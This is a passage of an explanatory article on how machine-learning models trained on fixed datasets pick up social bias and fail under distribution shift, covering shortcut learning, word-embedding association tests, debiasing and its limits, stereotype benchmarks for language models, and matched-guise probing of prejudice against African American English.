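# Bias and brittleness in AI models trained on fixed datasets

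## What a model learns from a fixed dataset

Machine learning is a way of making software by fitting it to examples instead of writing out its rules. A programmer who wanted a spam filter in 1990 might have typed in a list of suspicious words. A programmer today would collect a few hundred thousand emails that people have already labeled as spam or not spam, and run a procedure that searches for a formula that reproduces the labels. That formula, with its adjustable numbers set, is the model. Most models now in use, from credit scores to chatbots, were made this way, and most of them learned from a closed dataset, which is a collection of examples that someone fixed before training began. The model cannot add to it by taking actions or asking questions. A closed dataset can be public, as a copy of Wikipedia saved on a given day is.

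Critics of models trained on fixed datasets complain that the models learn society's prejudices from their data, that they fail when the world stops resembling the data, and that their use strengthens people who already hold power. Critics often make these claims together, but they are separate and need separate evidence. The first two do share a cause, which is the way models are fitted to data.

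### Fitting by average error

The training data are pairs. Each has an input x (an email) and a label y (the right answer, here "spam" or "not spam"). The model f turns x into a guess, and a loss function ℓ turns the guess and the label into a number for how bad the guess was. Training searches for the settings of f that make the average of these numbers as small as possible:

average loss = (1/n) × ( ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + ℓ(f(x₂), y₂) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ) )

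Statisticians call this average the empirical risk. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, explains that it stands in for the expected loss over the whole population from which the examples came, which nobody can compute. The procedure takes a small batch of examples, works out whether raising or lowering each adjustable number slightly would reduce the loss on that batch, changes the numbers accordingly, and moves on to the next batch. Language models learn the same way in pre-training, the first and longest stage of their training. The input is a stretch of text and the label is whatever comes next, so the text supplies its own labels. Post-training then uses hand-picked examples, human ratings or tasks that a program can check.

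Every example has the same weight in that average. A group that makes up 5% of the examples supplies only 5% of the terms in the sum, so the average can be low even when the model does badly on that group. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) points out that minority groups, such as non-native speakers using a speech recogniser, tend to have higher losses as a result. The average also doesn't depend on why an answer is right, so a model can rely on any feature of the input that lowers it.

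A neural network (the kind of model behind most current AI) computes a series of intermediate lists of numbers between input and answer. A photograph goes in as brightness values, each layer of arithmetic turns one list into another, and a simple final step can easily tell the labels apart from the last list. These lists are the learned representation of the photograph. Words are also represented by lists, which are similar for words that appear in similar sentences. The entries take whatever values helped to lower the loss, without anyone assigning them a meaning, and the results can be surprising. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) shows a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin texture, which standard networks label an elephant.

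The internal features a network learns for one task are also reused for others. *Datasets*, a chapter of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, describes this as common practice with networks trained on the ImageNet benchmark. The benchmark has 1,000 categories, of which 118 are dog breeds and three are kinds of person: groom, baseball player and scuba diver.

### Shortcuts and shifts

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but not in general. In a toy example, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. At least three rules solve this task: use the shape, count the white pixels (the moons were smaller), or use the position. The network learned the position rule. It did very well on new pictures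 laid out the same way, but did no better than chance once the stars and moons moved. Nothing in the training pictures favours shape, which people would call the intended answer, over position, so fitting those pictures more carefully would not have helped.

The same can happen with real photographs. Cows are mostly photographed on grass, and Geirhos and colleagues describe classifiers that recognise cows well there but not on a beach. They also cite a pneumonia detector that had largely learned to identify which hospital an X-ray came from. Bigger datasets do not solve the problem by themselves, because most of the added cow photographs will probably show grass too.

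What exposes a shortcut is a distribution shift, a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it meets in use. Write p(x, y) for the probability of meeting input x together with label y. A shift means that this probability differs between training and use. It splits into parts in two ways, as p(x) × p(y|x) or as p(y) × p(x|y), and Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, sort shifts by which part moves:

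| What changes | Name | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| The inputs, p(x) | Covariate shift | A model trained on photos of cats and dogs has to sort cartoons of them |
| The frequency of the labels, p(y) | Label shift | A disease becomes more common, while its symptoms stay the same |
| The relation between input and label, p(y\|x) | Concept shift | The usual name for a soft drink changes from one part of the United States to another |

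Time alone can cause a concept shift. A language model trained only on text from before 2023 may answer that Lionel Messi plays for Paris Saint-Germain, although the correct answer has since changed to Inter Miami.

If only the inputs have changed, engineers can correct for the shift by giving more weight to the training examples that resemble the new inputs. Dive into Deep Learning notes that this works only if every kind of case in the new setting had some chance of appearing in the old one, because weighting cannot make up for missing examples. If shifts can be arbitrary, learning is impossible. Suppose that from tomorrow everyone calls cats "dogs" and dogs "cats". The pictures would look exactly as before, so no model could detect the change from them.

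### One rule, two failures

Brittleness and bias can have the same cause, as in this invented example. A bank has records of 1,000 past borrowers and wants to predict who will repay. One feature is whether the borrower has stayed at the same address for two years, which the bank uses as a proxy, or measurable stand-in, for reliability. This feature matches the outcome for 950 borrowers, of whom 475 stayed and repaid and 475 moved and defaulted. The other 50 are seasonal farm workers, who move with the harvest and all repaid. A second feature, a history of paying bills on time, correctly predicts the outcome for 93% of borrowers in each group. To keep the arithmetic simple, the model can use only one of the two features.

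A model trained to minimize average error relies on the address, because it is 95% accurate, compared with 93% for the alternative. Then the bank opens branches in a fruit-growing region, where half the applicants are seasonal workers.

| Share of correct predictions | Address rule | Bill-payment rule |
|---|---|---|
| Past borrowers, 5% of them seasonal workers | 95% | 93% |
| Later applicants, 50% of them seasonal workers | 50% | 93% |
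| Seasonal workers, before and after | 0% | 93% |
| Everyone else, before and after | 100% | 93% |

If m is the share of seasonal workers, the address rule's accuracy is (1 − m) × 100% + m × 0%, or 1 − m. Raising m from 0.05 to 0.5 lowers the model's accuracy from 95% to 50%, even though its accuracy within each group stays the same. The model was already wrong about every seasonal worker before the bank used it in the new region, though the bank's engineers would say that it broke there.

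The type of shift depends on what information is available. In the full files, which include occupation, the inputs change because more farm workers apply. For a model that receives only addresses, the relation between moving and repayment changes. Among the past borrowers who had moved, 50 out of 525 repaid, about 10%. If the other applicants in the new region split as before, 500 out of every 750 movers will repay.

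The bank example is simplified, because real models combine many features and large networks can memorise exceptions, but a well-known experiment comes close to it. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appeared on water and 95% of landbirds on land. In the test set, each type of bird appeared equally often on both backgrounds. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed waterbirds on land. A standard network classified every training image correctly, including those 56. On new images, its average accuracy was 97.3%, weighted by each group's share of the training set, but its accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background was 60.0%. It had fitted the exceptions in the training set without learning enough from them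 to classify new ones reliably.

"Group" here means a set of images, but in the team's second test each set also corresponded to a group of people. The test used 162,770 photographs of celebrities. The model had to tell blond hair from dark, and the misleading feature was gender. Blond men were the smallest group, with 1,387 pictures. Average accuracy was 94.8%, but accuracy on the worst group was 41.1%.

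In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) explain mathematically why a network favours the shortcut. They analysed a small network trained on data where the correct label depends on whether two inputs differ, so neither is useful alone, while a third input usually matches the label. They proved that the network learns to use the third input first, and exponentially fast, and that this hinders it from learning the real rule. As the share of exceptions shrinks towards zero, accuracy approaches 100% on the majority and 0% on the exceptions, as with the bank's address rule. The proof covers only this extreme case. When the share of exceptions stays constant, they found preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns the real rule but also keeps the shortcut.

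These failures are not inevitable. Sagawa and colleagues retrained their networks to lower the loss of whichever group was doing worst, and added a strong penalty to stop the networks from memorising the training data. Worst-group accuracy rose to 84.6% on the birds and 86.7% on the celebrities, while average accuracy stayed above 93% on both. Since the data were the same, much of the original failure came from the choice of what to minimise. However, this method requires knowing the groups in advance. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared several such remedies under harsher conditions, with little data and very few exceptions to the false correlation. They report that labelling the groups by hand is often infeasible, and that an automatic tool for finding them struggled. With so few exceptions in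 the validation data, they also could not reliably pick the best version of a model. Test sets often contain the same false correlation as the training set, and the average score then does not reveal the problem.

### Two meanings of bias

In statistics, an estimate is biased if it is too high or too low on average, like a bathroom scale that reads two kilos heavy. A model is socially biased if it systematically describes, judges or serves social groups differently in ways the task does not justify. People have to judge whether the task justifies a difference, because no formula can determine this.

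A model can have either kind of bias without the other. One that overestimates every house price in a city by 5% is statistically biased but may treat no group worse than another. The reverse case matters more here. *Social Science Is Necessary for Operationalizing Socially Responsible Foundation Models* (Davies, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) cites a figure that only 19% of Wikipedia's biographies are about women. A model that reproduced this share exactly would be an unbiased estimator of Wikipedia's content but a poor guide to who has done something worth recording.

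Social bias can enter a dataset at several points, the most familiar being the choice of who is in the data. TIMIT, a collection of recorded sentences that shaped early speech recognition, has 630 speakers, of whom 578 were white and 70% were men. They were mostly employees of Texas Instruments. Bias can also enter through labels, since people usually write them. In *Data and its (dis)contents*, a survey of how researchers build datasets, Paullada, Raji and colleagues (2021) cite a collection of comments for training toxicity filters in which words for queer identities appeared disproportionately often in comments labeled "toxic". They also describe an attempt to rebuild ImageNet by its original method, in which changing how many annotators had to agree on a label produced a very different dataset.

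The choice of what to predict can also cause errors, and these would remain even if the sample were perfectly representative. A German research competition in 2020 asked for systems that would use short pieces of students' writing to rank them by IQ scores and grades, on the assumption that the writing contains that information. In another case, a model seemed able to predict sexual orientation from dating-site photographs, but an audit that Paullada and colleagues discuss found it was picking up grooming and self-presentation.

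Fitting a model also adds bias because it optimizes for the average, and tuning adds more if engineers keep whichever version scores best overall. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) notes that race or gender can itself become the shortcut a model uses. The harm also depends on how people use the model. A bank could refuse everyone with a low score, or it could phone them and ask about their work, and the harm would differ even though the model was the same. Abeba Birhane's entry on algorithmic bias in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science treats it as a myth that data are the only source of bias, despite the slogan "bias in, bias out."

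### What it would mean to reinforce power

Birhane also reports a more basic objection, that "bias" is too mild a word because it makes harms look like accidents and draws attention away from who builds these systems and who is subject to them. Davies and colleagues argue that new technology can reproduce systems of power, by which they mean the structures and institutions that shape, maintain and distribute power in a society. This claim is hard to test in such a general form, but it can be broken into narrower claims that evidence could refute.

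A model's errors do not always fall hardest on groups that are already disadvantaged, so error rates need to be checked for each group. *Fairness and Machine Learning* reports results for a simple model that predicts who earns more than $50,000, using a popular dataset drawn from the 1994 US census. The model is right about 85% of the time overall, but 91% of the time for Black people and nearly 93% for women. The book describes this pattern as atypical. Almost everyone in those two groups earned less than the cutoff, so predicting "less" was nearly always correct. A model could reach such figures while missing most of the women who did earn more, so the kind of error matters as well as the number.

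Power might also grow through a feedback loop, in which a model's outputs change the data that it or a later model learns from. If the invented bank refuses everyone who has moved, its next dataset will contain no movers, and so no evidence against the address rule. Hashimoto and colleagues proved that something similar can happen when people are free to leave. Users whom a product serves badly stop using it, their share of the data shrinks, and the next model fits them even worse, so even a model that starts out fair can become unfair. Following the data over time would test for this. Feedback loops do not always favour the powerful, however. Dive into Deep Learning describes a hypothetical lender who discovers that borrowers in Oxford shoes repay more often than those in sneakers, and starts lending on that basis. Soon every applicant wears Oxfords, and the lender's model can no longer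 predict who will repay.

A third version is that whoever operates the model chooses which errors other people must bear. All 50 of the bank's mistakes on its past borrowers are false positives, people flagged as bad risks who would have repaid. If it had lent to everybody, it would have made 475 mistakes, all of them loans that borrowers didn't repay. The bank picks the point between these extremes, and the applicants have no say. The evidence to look for here is a record of who set the threshold, what alternatives they had, and whom the errors affected.

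### How closed is closed?

Few large systems are closed in the strictest sense. Engineers can retrain a model every month or update it after each new observation (online learning). They can also attach a search engine, so the model reads retrieved documents before it answers. That deals with the question about Messi, but the model still interprets the question and the retrieved page using representations learned from past data. It also learned when to search from past data.

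In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on 500 factual questions, for which web search helps, and 500 mathematics problems, for which it does not. In one run, they put a meaningless tag resembling a web index number before every factual question. After training, they put the same tag before school arithmetic problems, and the model searched the web on 40.1% of them, compared with 0.9% of the same problems without the tag. Its accuracy was 83.0% with the tag and 84.4% without, so checking only final answers would have missed the habit. In other runs, they put tags resembling program code on the mathematics problems, but these had no comparable effect on the use of the model's code tool; training had improved its factual answers but hardly its mathematics. Adding a penalty for every tool call that a second language model classified as unnecessary reduced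 searches on the tagged arithmetic problems to 0.2%, without anyone having to identify the tag.

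## Stereotyped word associations learned from text

Some of the clearest early evidence that models absorb social bias from text comes from word vectors, the lists of numbers that represented words in language software before today's chatbots. They are still worth studying because they are simple enough to check by hand and large language models learn from the same kind of statistics.

### From counts to vectors

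A word vector starts with counting. For each word in a large collection of text, a program records which other words turn up within, say, ten words of it. Here is an invented miniature:

| | near "gift" | near "sting" | near "garden" |
|---|---|---|---|
| rose | 40 | 2 | 30 |
| daisy | 20 | 1 | 15 |
| wasp | 1 | 50 | 20 |

Each row is a vector. The usual way to compare two vectors is the cosine of the angle between them, cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|), which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Rose and daisy have a cosine of 1 because daisy's counts are half of rose's. Rose and wasp have a cosine of about 0.27. Two words can have a high cosine without ever appearing together, as long as they appear with the same other words.

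A real table of this kind has millions of columns, mostly filled with zeros. GloVe, a widely used method, compresses each row into a few hundred numbers, chosen so that multiplying two words' vectors roughly gives the logarithm of how often the words occur together. This compression affects how strong the associations are. In *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017) report that earlier pilot work using raw counts found much weaker associations.

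Raw counts can also be misleading. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) note in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* that the phrase "male nurse" is several times more frequent than "female nurse", because writers mention what is unusual. The vector for "nurse" is still closer to "female", because it depends on all the words that surround "nurse", not just that phrase.

### The association test

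Caliskan and colleagues wanted to know whether such vectors contain the biases that psychologists measure in people. In the Implicit Association Test, people sort words as fast as they can, and they are quicker when the pairing feels natural to them (flowers with pleasant words, insects with unpleasant ones). The Word Embedding Association Test replaces reaction time with the cosine. It takes two sets of target words, X and Y, and two sets of attribute words, A and B. Each target word w gets a score:

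s(w, A, B) = average cosine of w with the words in A − average cosine of w with the words in B

The effect size d then compares the two target sets:

d = (average s over X − average s over Y) / standard deviation of s over all the target words

Suppose the word vectors have two dimensions, A contains only "office", at (1, 0), and B contains only "home", at (0, 1). If each name's vector has length 1, its cosines with "office" and "home" are its first and second coordinates.

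| Name | Vector | s |
|---|---|---|
| John | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.68 |
| Paul | (0.80, 0.60) | 0.20 |
| Amy | (0.60, 0.80) | −0.20 |
| Lisa | (0.28, 0.96) | −0.68 |

The men's names average 0.44 and the women's −0.44, a gap of 0.88. The standard deviation of the four scores is 0.50, so d is about 1.76. *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016), the first draft of the same work, gives the maximum d as 2. To see whether chance could explain the gap, the test splits the names into two equal groups in every possible way and counts how often the gap is larger. Four names allow only six such splits, so having the largest gap among them is weak evidence against chance. The published tests used between 6 and 32 words per group.

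The team ran the test on ready-made GloVe vectors of 300 numbers each, built from 840 billion words of web text, with word lists that psychologists had already used on people. These are seven of the results:

| Comparison | d, people | d, word vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Flowers vs insects, pleasant vs unpleasant | 1.35 | 1.50 |
| Instruments vs weapons, pleasant vs unpleasant | 1.66 | 1.53 |
| European American vs African American names, pleasant vs unpleasant | 1.17 | 1.41 |
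| Male vs female names, career vs family | 0.72 | 1.81 |
| Mathematics vs arts, male vs female terms | 0.82 | 1.06 |
| Science vs arts, male vs female terms | 1.47 | 1.24 |
| Young vs old people's names, pleasant vs unpleasant | 1.42 | 1.21 |

Every human bias tested also appeared in the word vectors. The two columns are not on a common scale because the "subjects" are people in the left-hand column and words in the right-hand column.

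The effect sizes also need some care because d measures the gap between groups relative to the spread of the scores. If the four scores above were 0.6, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, all four names would lean towards "office" and the gap between men's and women's names would shrink from 0.88 to 0.40, yet d would rise to 1.94 because the scores would be less spread out. *ML-EAT* (2024) reports that in real vectors, young and old people's names both lie closer to the pleasant words, despite the d of 1.21 in the table. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) cites a proof by Ethayarajh and colleagues that the test systematically overestimates bias, and *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation* (2023) criticizes the short word lists and lack of control words.

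The race result has held up better than these criticisms might suggest. *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data* (2018) repeated the test with larger lists of emotion words and again found that European American names were more closely associated with pleasant words, but it found no clear difference between men's and women's names. *What are the biases in my word embedding?* (2018) searched three public sets of vectors automatically, without choosing stereotypes to test in advance, and the biases it found largely matched stereotypes that human raters recognised.

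### Do the vectors only record facts?

The vectors' associations between occupations and gender largely reflect real patterns in the US workforce. Caliskan and colleagues measured how strongly the vectors associated the names of 50 occupations with female words, and compared this with the percentage of women in each job in 2015 US labour statistics. The correlation was 0.90. For first names that both sexes use, the correlation with the 1990 census was 0.84.

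A correlation of 0.90 means that the vectors put the jobs in roughly the right order. The correlation would be the same if every job's association were twice as strong, so it can't rule out exaggeration. How often people write about something also doesn't reliably show how common it is. *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation* points out that people write about heads more often than kidneys, although heads are no more common.

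The reply does much worse on race. No labour statistic stands behind the finding that some Americans' names sit closer to "love" and "peace" than others'. One could object that the list of unpleasant words includes "poverty" and "jail", and that these are unequally distributed in fact. But then the vectors have turned people's circumstances into a property of their names. Caliskan and colleagues also tested names from a field experiment in which economists had answered 1,300 job advertisements with nearly 5,000 résumés that were identical apart from the name. Applicants with European American names were 50% more likely to get an interview offer. In the vectors, those names were again the more pleasant ones, with effect sizes of 1.50 and 1.28 on two different word lists. The résumés were the same, so there was no difference in qualifications for an association to record. (This doesn't show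 that software using the vectors would have rejected anybody. Nobody ran that test here.)

Even an accurate statistic can be inappropriate for a task. Bolukbasi and colleagues imagine a search for computer science PhD students at Carnegie Mellon University, whose directory had 127 student pages that differed only in the names. Word vectors that place computing terms closer to "John" than to "Mary" would cause the search to rank John's page above Mary's. Mary is also a computer science PhD student, so the proportion of women in her field does not justify ranking her page lower.

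### Removing a gender direction

The first draft by Caliskan-Islam and colleagues argued that nobody could entirely eliminate prejudice from such a system and that designers would have to compensate for it. Bolukbasi and colleagues were more hopeful, reasoning that if gender is a direction in the vector space, one can delete it. In the vectors they used, which were trained on Google News, subtracting "woman" from "man" gives nearly the same result as subtracting "homemaker" from "computer programmer".

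To find the direction, they subtracted the vectors of word pairs such as "she" and "he" or "mother" and "father", and looked for the line along which these differences mostly lie. Responsibly's *Demo*, a software walkthrough of the method, puts 60.5% of the variation along the first such line and 12.7% along the second. Call that line g, with length 1. The projection step takes each word that ought to be neutral, such as "nurse", and subtracts the part of it that lies along g:

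w′ = w − (w · g) g

The result is then rescaled to length 1. Words that are gendered by definition, such as "mother", keep their gender, but a further step adjusts pairs like "he" and "she" so that "nurse" is equally far from both.

In their 2019 paper *Lipstick on a Pig*, Hila Gonen and Yoav Goldberg showed that much of the gender bias remains after debiasing. They took the 500 most male-leaning and 500 most female-leaning words from the original vectors and had a program sort them into two clusters without any information about gender. The clusters matched the words' original leanings 99.9% of the time before debiasing and 92.5% of the time after it.

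An invented example in three dimensions shows why. Let the first number be the gender direction.

| Word | Before | After projection and rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| nurse | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
| receptionist | (0.6, 0.64, 0.48) | (0, 0.8, 0.6) |
| captain | (−0.6, −0.64, 0.48) | (0, −0.8, 0.6) |

All three words now have no gender by the official measure. Yet "nurse" has a cosine of 0.8 with "receptionist" and −0.8 with "captain", because the second number still separates the jobs in the same way. Stereotyped words share many contexts besides "he" and "she", and the projection removes only one of 300 dimensions.

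Bolukbasi and colleagues had anticipated part of this problem, which they called indirect bias. In their example, "receptionist" lies much closer to "softball" than to "football". Their method helped in that case. "Receptionist", "registered nurse" and "waitress" dropped out of the five occupations nearest the softball end, and "infielder" and "major leaguer" entered. The projection therefore changed more than the one measurement it was designed for, but far less than readers might expect from the word "debiasing".

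### When language models acquire the associations

A language model computes a new vector for a word in each sentence where it appears, so researchers can't inspect a single vector for "nurse". They usually compare the probabilities of whole sentences instead. The largest study of how models' preferences between sentences develop, *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), examined more than 780 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. Most came from two families of open models, Pythia and OLMo 2 (in sizes of 1, 7 and 13 billion adjustable parameters).

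They used two sets of test sentences. CrowS-Pairs, in a revised English version, has 1,677 pairs such as "Old people can't learn new tricks" and the same sentence about young people. The part of StereoSet they used has 2,106 examples, built in a similar way. The bias score is the percentage of pairs for which the model gives the stereotyped sentence the higher probability, after an adjustment for length. A score of 50% would mean no overall preference. These are the CrowS-Pairs scores for OLMo 2 1B, the smallest of its family:

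| Kind of stereotype | Untrained | After 6.8% of pre-training | End of pre-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 46.1% | 58.1% | 59.7% | 59.7% |
| Gender | 56.9% | 63.4% | 64.7% | 65.6% |
| Race | 52.6% | 58.5% | 59.4% | 56.3% |
| Nationality | 38.4% | 50.9% | 53.2% | 57.9% |
| Religion | 20.7% | 43.2% | 43.2% | 44.1% |
| Disability | 52.3% | 75.4% | 75.4% | 70.8% |

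The overall score rose by 13.6 points during pre-training, and 12 of those came in the first 130,000 of about 1.9 million steps. Nearly two-thirds of the rise came in the first 10,000 steps, or half a percent of training. The model's general language ability also improved fastest early on, but it kept improving after the bias score leveled off. The other models' scores also rose early.

Yahia and colleagues suspected that the models were picking up which words go together, as the word vectors had. To check, they went back to samples of the training text and calculated how much more often two words occur near each other than chance would predict:

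PMI(u, v) = log₂ [ P(u, v) / ( P(u) × P(v) ) ]

A pointwise mutual information (PMI) of 1 means that two words appear together twice as often as chance would predict. For a test pair that calls Italians lazy in one sentence and diligent in the other, the researchers subtracted the PMI of "Italy" and "diligent" from that of "Italy" and "lazy", counting words up to 40 places apart. They then tested whether the model leaned more towards the stereotype on pairs with larger differences, controlling for word frequency and sentence length. There was no correlation at the start of training. From step 2,000 onwards, it was positive and statistically significant on both benchmarks and in both models they checked. For OLMo 2, it then stayed fairly stable through post-training.

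This is good evidence that the associations come from the text, but it is correlational, so some third feature of the sentences could drive both quantities. A stronger test would be to change how often chosen pairs co-occur in the text, retrain the model, and see whether those pairs' scores changed accordingly.

### Different seeds, different data

If the associations come from the data, chance events in training shouldn't matter much, and changing the data should. The first prediction was fairly accurate. Yahia and colleagues compared ten versions of a smaller Pythia model that differed only in the random seed, the number that sets a network's starting values and the order of its data. Their final CrowS-Pairs scores ranged from 48.8% to 52.8%, and their StereoSet scores from 56.6% to 59.5%. Scores for single categories varied more, with those for stereotypes about physical appearance differing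 by up to 19 points, but that category has only 72 sentence pairs, so the difference amounts to 14 of them. Choosing a favorable seed would not solve the problem, because the least biased seed on one benchmark was not the least biased on the other.

Changing the training data had less consistent effects. The team tested 25 models of identical design, each trained on 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from a different dataset. Overall scores ranged from 52.0% to 59.8% on CrowS-Pairs and from 59.4% to 63.7% on StereoSet. Leaving out Reddit brought the gender scores closer to 50% on both benchmarks but moved the race scores in opposite directions. Leaving out FLAN, a collection of instructions paired with answers, lowered the overall CrowS-Pairs score but raised the physical appearance score. A filter that kept the top-ranked 10% of documents raised the CrowS-Pairs score by 3.7 points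 for one corpus and lowered it by 1.9 for another.

One likely reason is that the scores depend on ratios. Suppose a corpus links Italy with "lazy" 400 times and with "diligent" 280 times, a ratio of 1.43, and that Reddit supplies 100 and 80 of these. Without Reddit, the counts are 300 and 200, and the ratio rises to 1.5. Removing Reddit strengthens the stereotype because the rest of the corpus favors "lazy" even more than Reddit does. Each recipe also had the same total length, so text from other sources replaced whatever was removed. Filters of this sort also select for well-written or informative documents, which can be as stereotyped as any others.

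Noise may also explain some of the mixed results. The 95% confidence interval on each CrowS-Pairs score is about 2.4 points either way, and most of the changes from removing a source were smaller than that. A much stricter filter, which kept only the 3% of documents that a classifier for educational text ranked highest, produced one of the largest differences, lowering the CrowS-Pairs score from 59.2% to 52.0% and the StereoSet score from 61.9% to 60.0%. Data selection can evidently change these scores, although this filter discarded nearly all the documents.

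### What post-training left in place

Overall scores hardly changed in post-training, but a model could reach the same score by a different route. Yahia and colleagues looked inside with a technique called activation patching, which takes three runs. In the first, the model processes a sentence normally. In the second, they add random noise to the representation of the group word, which weakens the model's preference for the stereotype. In the third, they keep the noise but put back one internal state from the first run, and measure how much of the preference returns:

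recovery = (restored − noisy) / (normal − noisy)

Before post-training, OLMo 2 1B's preference for gender stereotypes, measured as an average difference in log-probability, fell from 0.241 to 0.145 when noise was added. Restoring the state of the group word at the first layer recovered 70% of the drop. More than half of the preference remained despite the noise, so part of it may have come from elsewhere in the sentence, or from one adjective being more common than the other.

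They repeated this before and after post-training in OLMo 2 1B, Qwen2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, for gender, race and profession. The recovery curves had similar shapes in all nine comparisons and never differed by more than 0.17. Then they swapped states between the two versions of each model. At the group word in the first layer, a state from the other version worked almost as well as the model's own, with differences of at most 0.024. The strength of the preferences shifted somewhat. For professions, it rose by 14.1% in OLMo 2 and 9.7% in Qwen and fell by 8.9% in Llama, though the margin of error for Llama includes no change.

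They conclude that effective debiasing has to happen during pre-training. The patching is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because post-training had barely changed these models' weights (corresponding weight matrices had a typical cosine of 0.987 or more), so one would expect their internal states to be interchangeable on almost any subject. The experiments also didn't test any method designed to reduce bias, in either pre-training or post-training. Post-training can have effects that tests using sentence pairs don't detect, such as hiding stereotypes that reappear in reactions to dialect, or reversing the usual preferences in hiring tests.

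### What the benchmarks measure

All of this evidence rests on CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, and both have drawn severe criticism. In *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (2021), Su Lin Blodgett and colleagues examined these two benchmarks and two similar ones, and found that they often lacked a clear statement of what they were measuring. Some pairs, including the one about salmon that gave the paper its title, express no recognisable stereotype or none that could hurt anyone. Others compare groups that are not natural counterparts, or change more than the group named, so a model may score one sentence higher because of its grammar or more common words. The revised CrowS-Pairs corrects some of these faults.

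The new study's own figures add to the doubts. OLMo 2 1B scored 20.7% for religion before training, when it had learned nothing about religion, so that score can only reflect the form of the sentences, such as how their words split into tokens. This also makes 50% a poor baseline for an unbiased model. By the usual reading, the trained model's 43.2% means that it leans slightly against religious stereotypes, but training moved its score more than 22 points towards them. The two benchmarks also disagree, with the ten Pythia models averaging 38% for religion on CrowS-Pairs and 64% on StereoSet. The finding that scores rise early is more reliable than any claim about how biased a finished model is, because it compares each model with itself on the same sentences.

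Tests that ask models questions can also mismeasure bias. BBQ, a multiple-choice benchmark, often describes two people and asks something that the description leaves open, such as whether the janitor or the scientist failed classes at school. The smaller OLMo 2 models strongly favoured particular answer letters whatever the question, which pushed their bias scores towards zero. Post-trained models may also avoid endorsing stereotypes they have learned. Zhou (2026), in *Social Bias in Chinese Large Language Models under Social Media Expressions*, gave six current models 73 stereotypes about gender, region and occupation. In a pilot that asked how plausible such statements were, 80% of the ratings were 1 or 2 out of 5. That fell to 47% when the question was how many people in society hold the view. All six models rated the stereotypes as more widespread than the same statements about a comparison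 group, by 0.84 to 2.08 points. This may reflect accurate knowledge of other people's prejudices rather than agreement with them. The ratings also depended on wording, and fell in five of the six models when slang or emoji were added to the statements.

Yahia and colleagues tested no model larger than 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The best evidence on larger models comes from *StereoTales* (Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues, 2026), which had 23 recent models write roughly 650,000 short stories in ten languages. Each prompt fixed one trait of the main character, such as religion or income, and the model chose the rest. The team kept pairs of traits if the association was statistically significant and the model chose the second trait at least twice as often as it did overall. Then 247 people in Britain rated whether these pairs reinforced a harmful stereotype.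 Every model produced between 20 and 45 harmful associations, including models that score almost perfectly on BBQ. For example, 12 of the 23 disproportionately gave Jewish characters jobs in finance.

Stronger models did no better than weaker ones. A quarter of the harmful associations appeared in at least half of the models. Le Jeune and colleagues attribute this overlap to shared training data and similar post-training, but could not separate the effects of the two. About half of a model's harmful associations appeared in only one or two of the ten languages. That would be consistent with models learning them from what people write in each language, though British raters may have missed stereotypes that are obvious elsewhere. Adding a prompt instruction that forbade stereotypes reduced the number of harmful associations, while asking for diverse and inclusive characters made little difference.

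## Prejudice against African American English in language models

The tests described so far name a group, such as Italians or Jewish people, and measure what a model associates with it. People also reveal their background through the way they write, and a model can react to that even if the text never mentions race. Most research on this concerns African American English, a dialect with its own grammatical rules. In "she be drinking", for example, "be" means she usually drinks.

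### Matched guise probing

Since the 1960s, sociolinguists have measured attitudes to dialects by playing people the same message in two dialects and asking what each speaker is like. Only the dialect changes, so it must account for any difference in the answers. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) adapts this "matched guise" technique to language models. The preprint came out in March, and Nature published the work in August.

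The researchers began with 2,019 tweets in African American English, each paired with a translation into standard American English. One tweet starts "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream" and ends "cus they be feelin too real". The translation has "I am" instead of "I be" and ends "because they feel too real". The researchers placed each version in a sentence for the model to continue, such as "A person who says '…' tends to be". They then recorded the probability the model gave each of 37 adjectives as the next word. They used nine wordings of the prompt to guard against quirks of phrasing.

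The score for an adjective x is an average over all the pairs:

q(x) = average of log [ p(x after the dialect version) / p(x after the standard version) ]

Suppose a model gives "lazy" a probability of 0.4% after the dialect version of one tweet and 0.2% after the standard version, and 0.3% after both versions of a second tweet. The natural logs of the two probability ratios are 0.69 and 0, so their average, q, is about 0.35. A positive q means the adjective is more strongly associated with the dialect. Because q depends only on ratios, an adjective can rank first even if the model would hardly ever write it.

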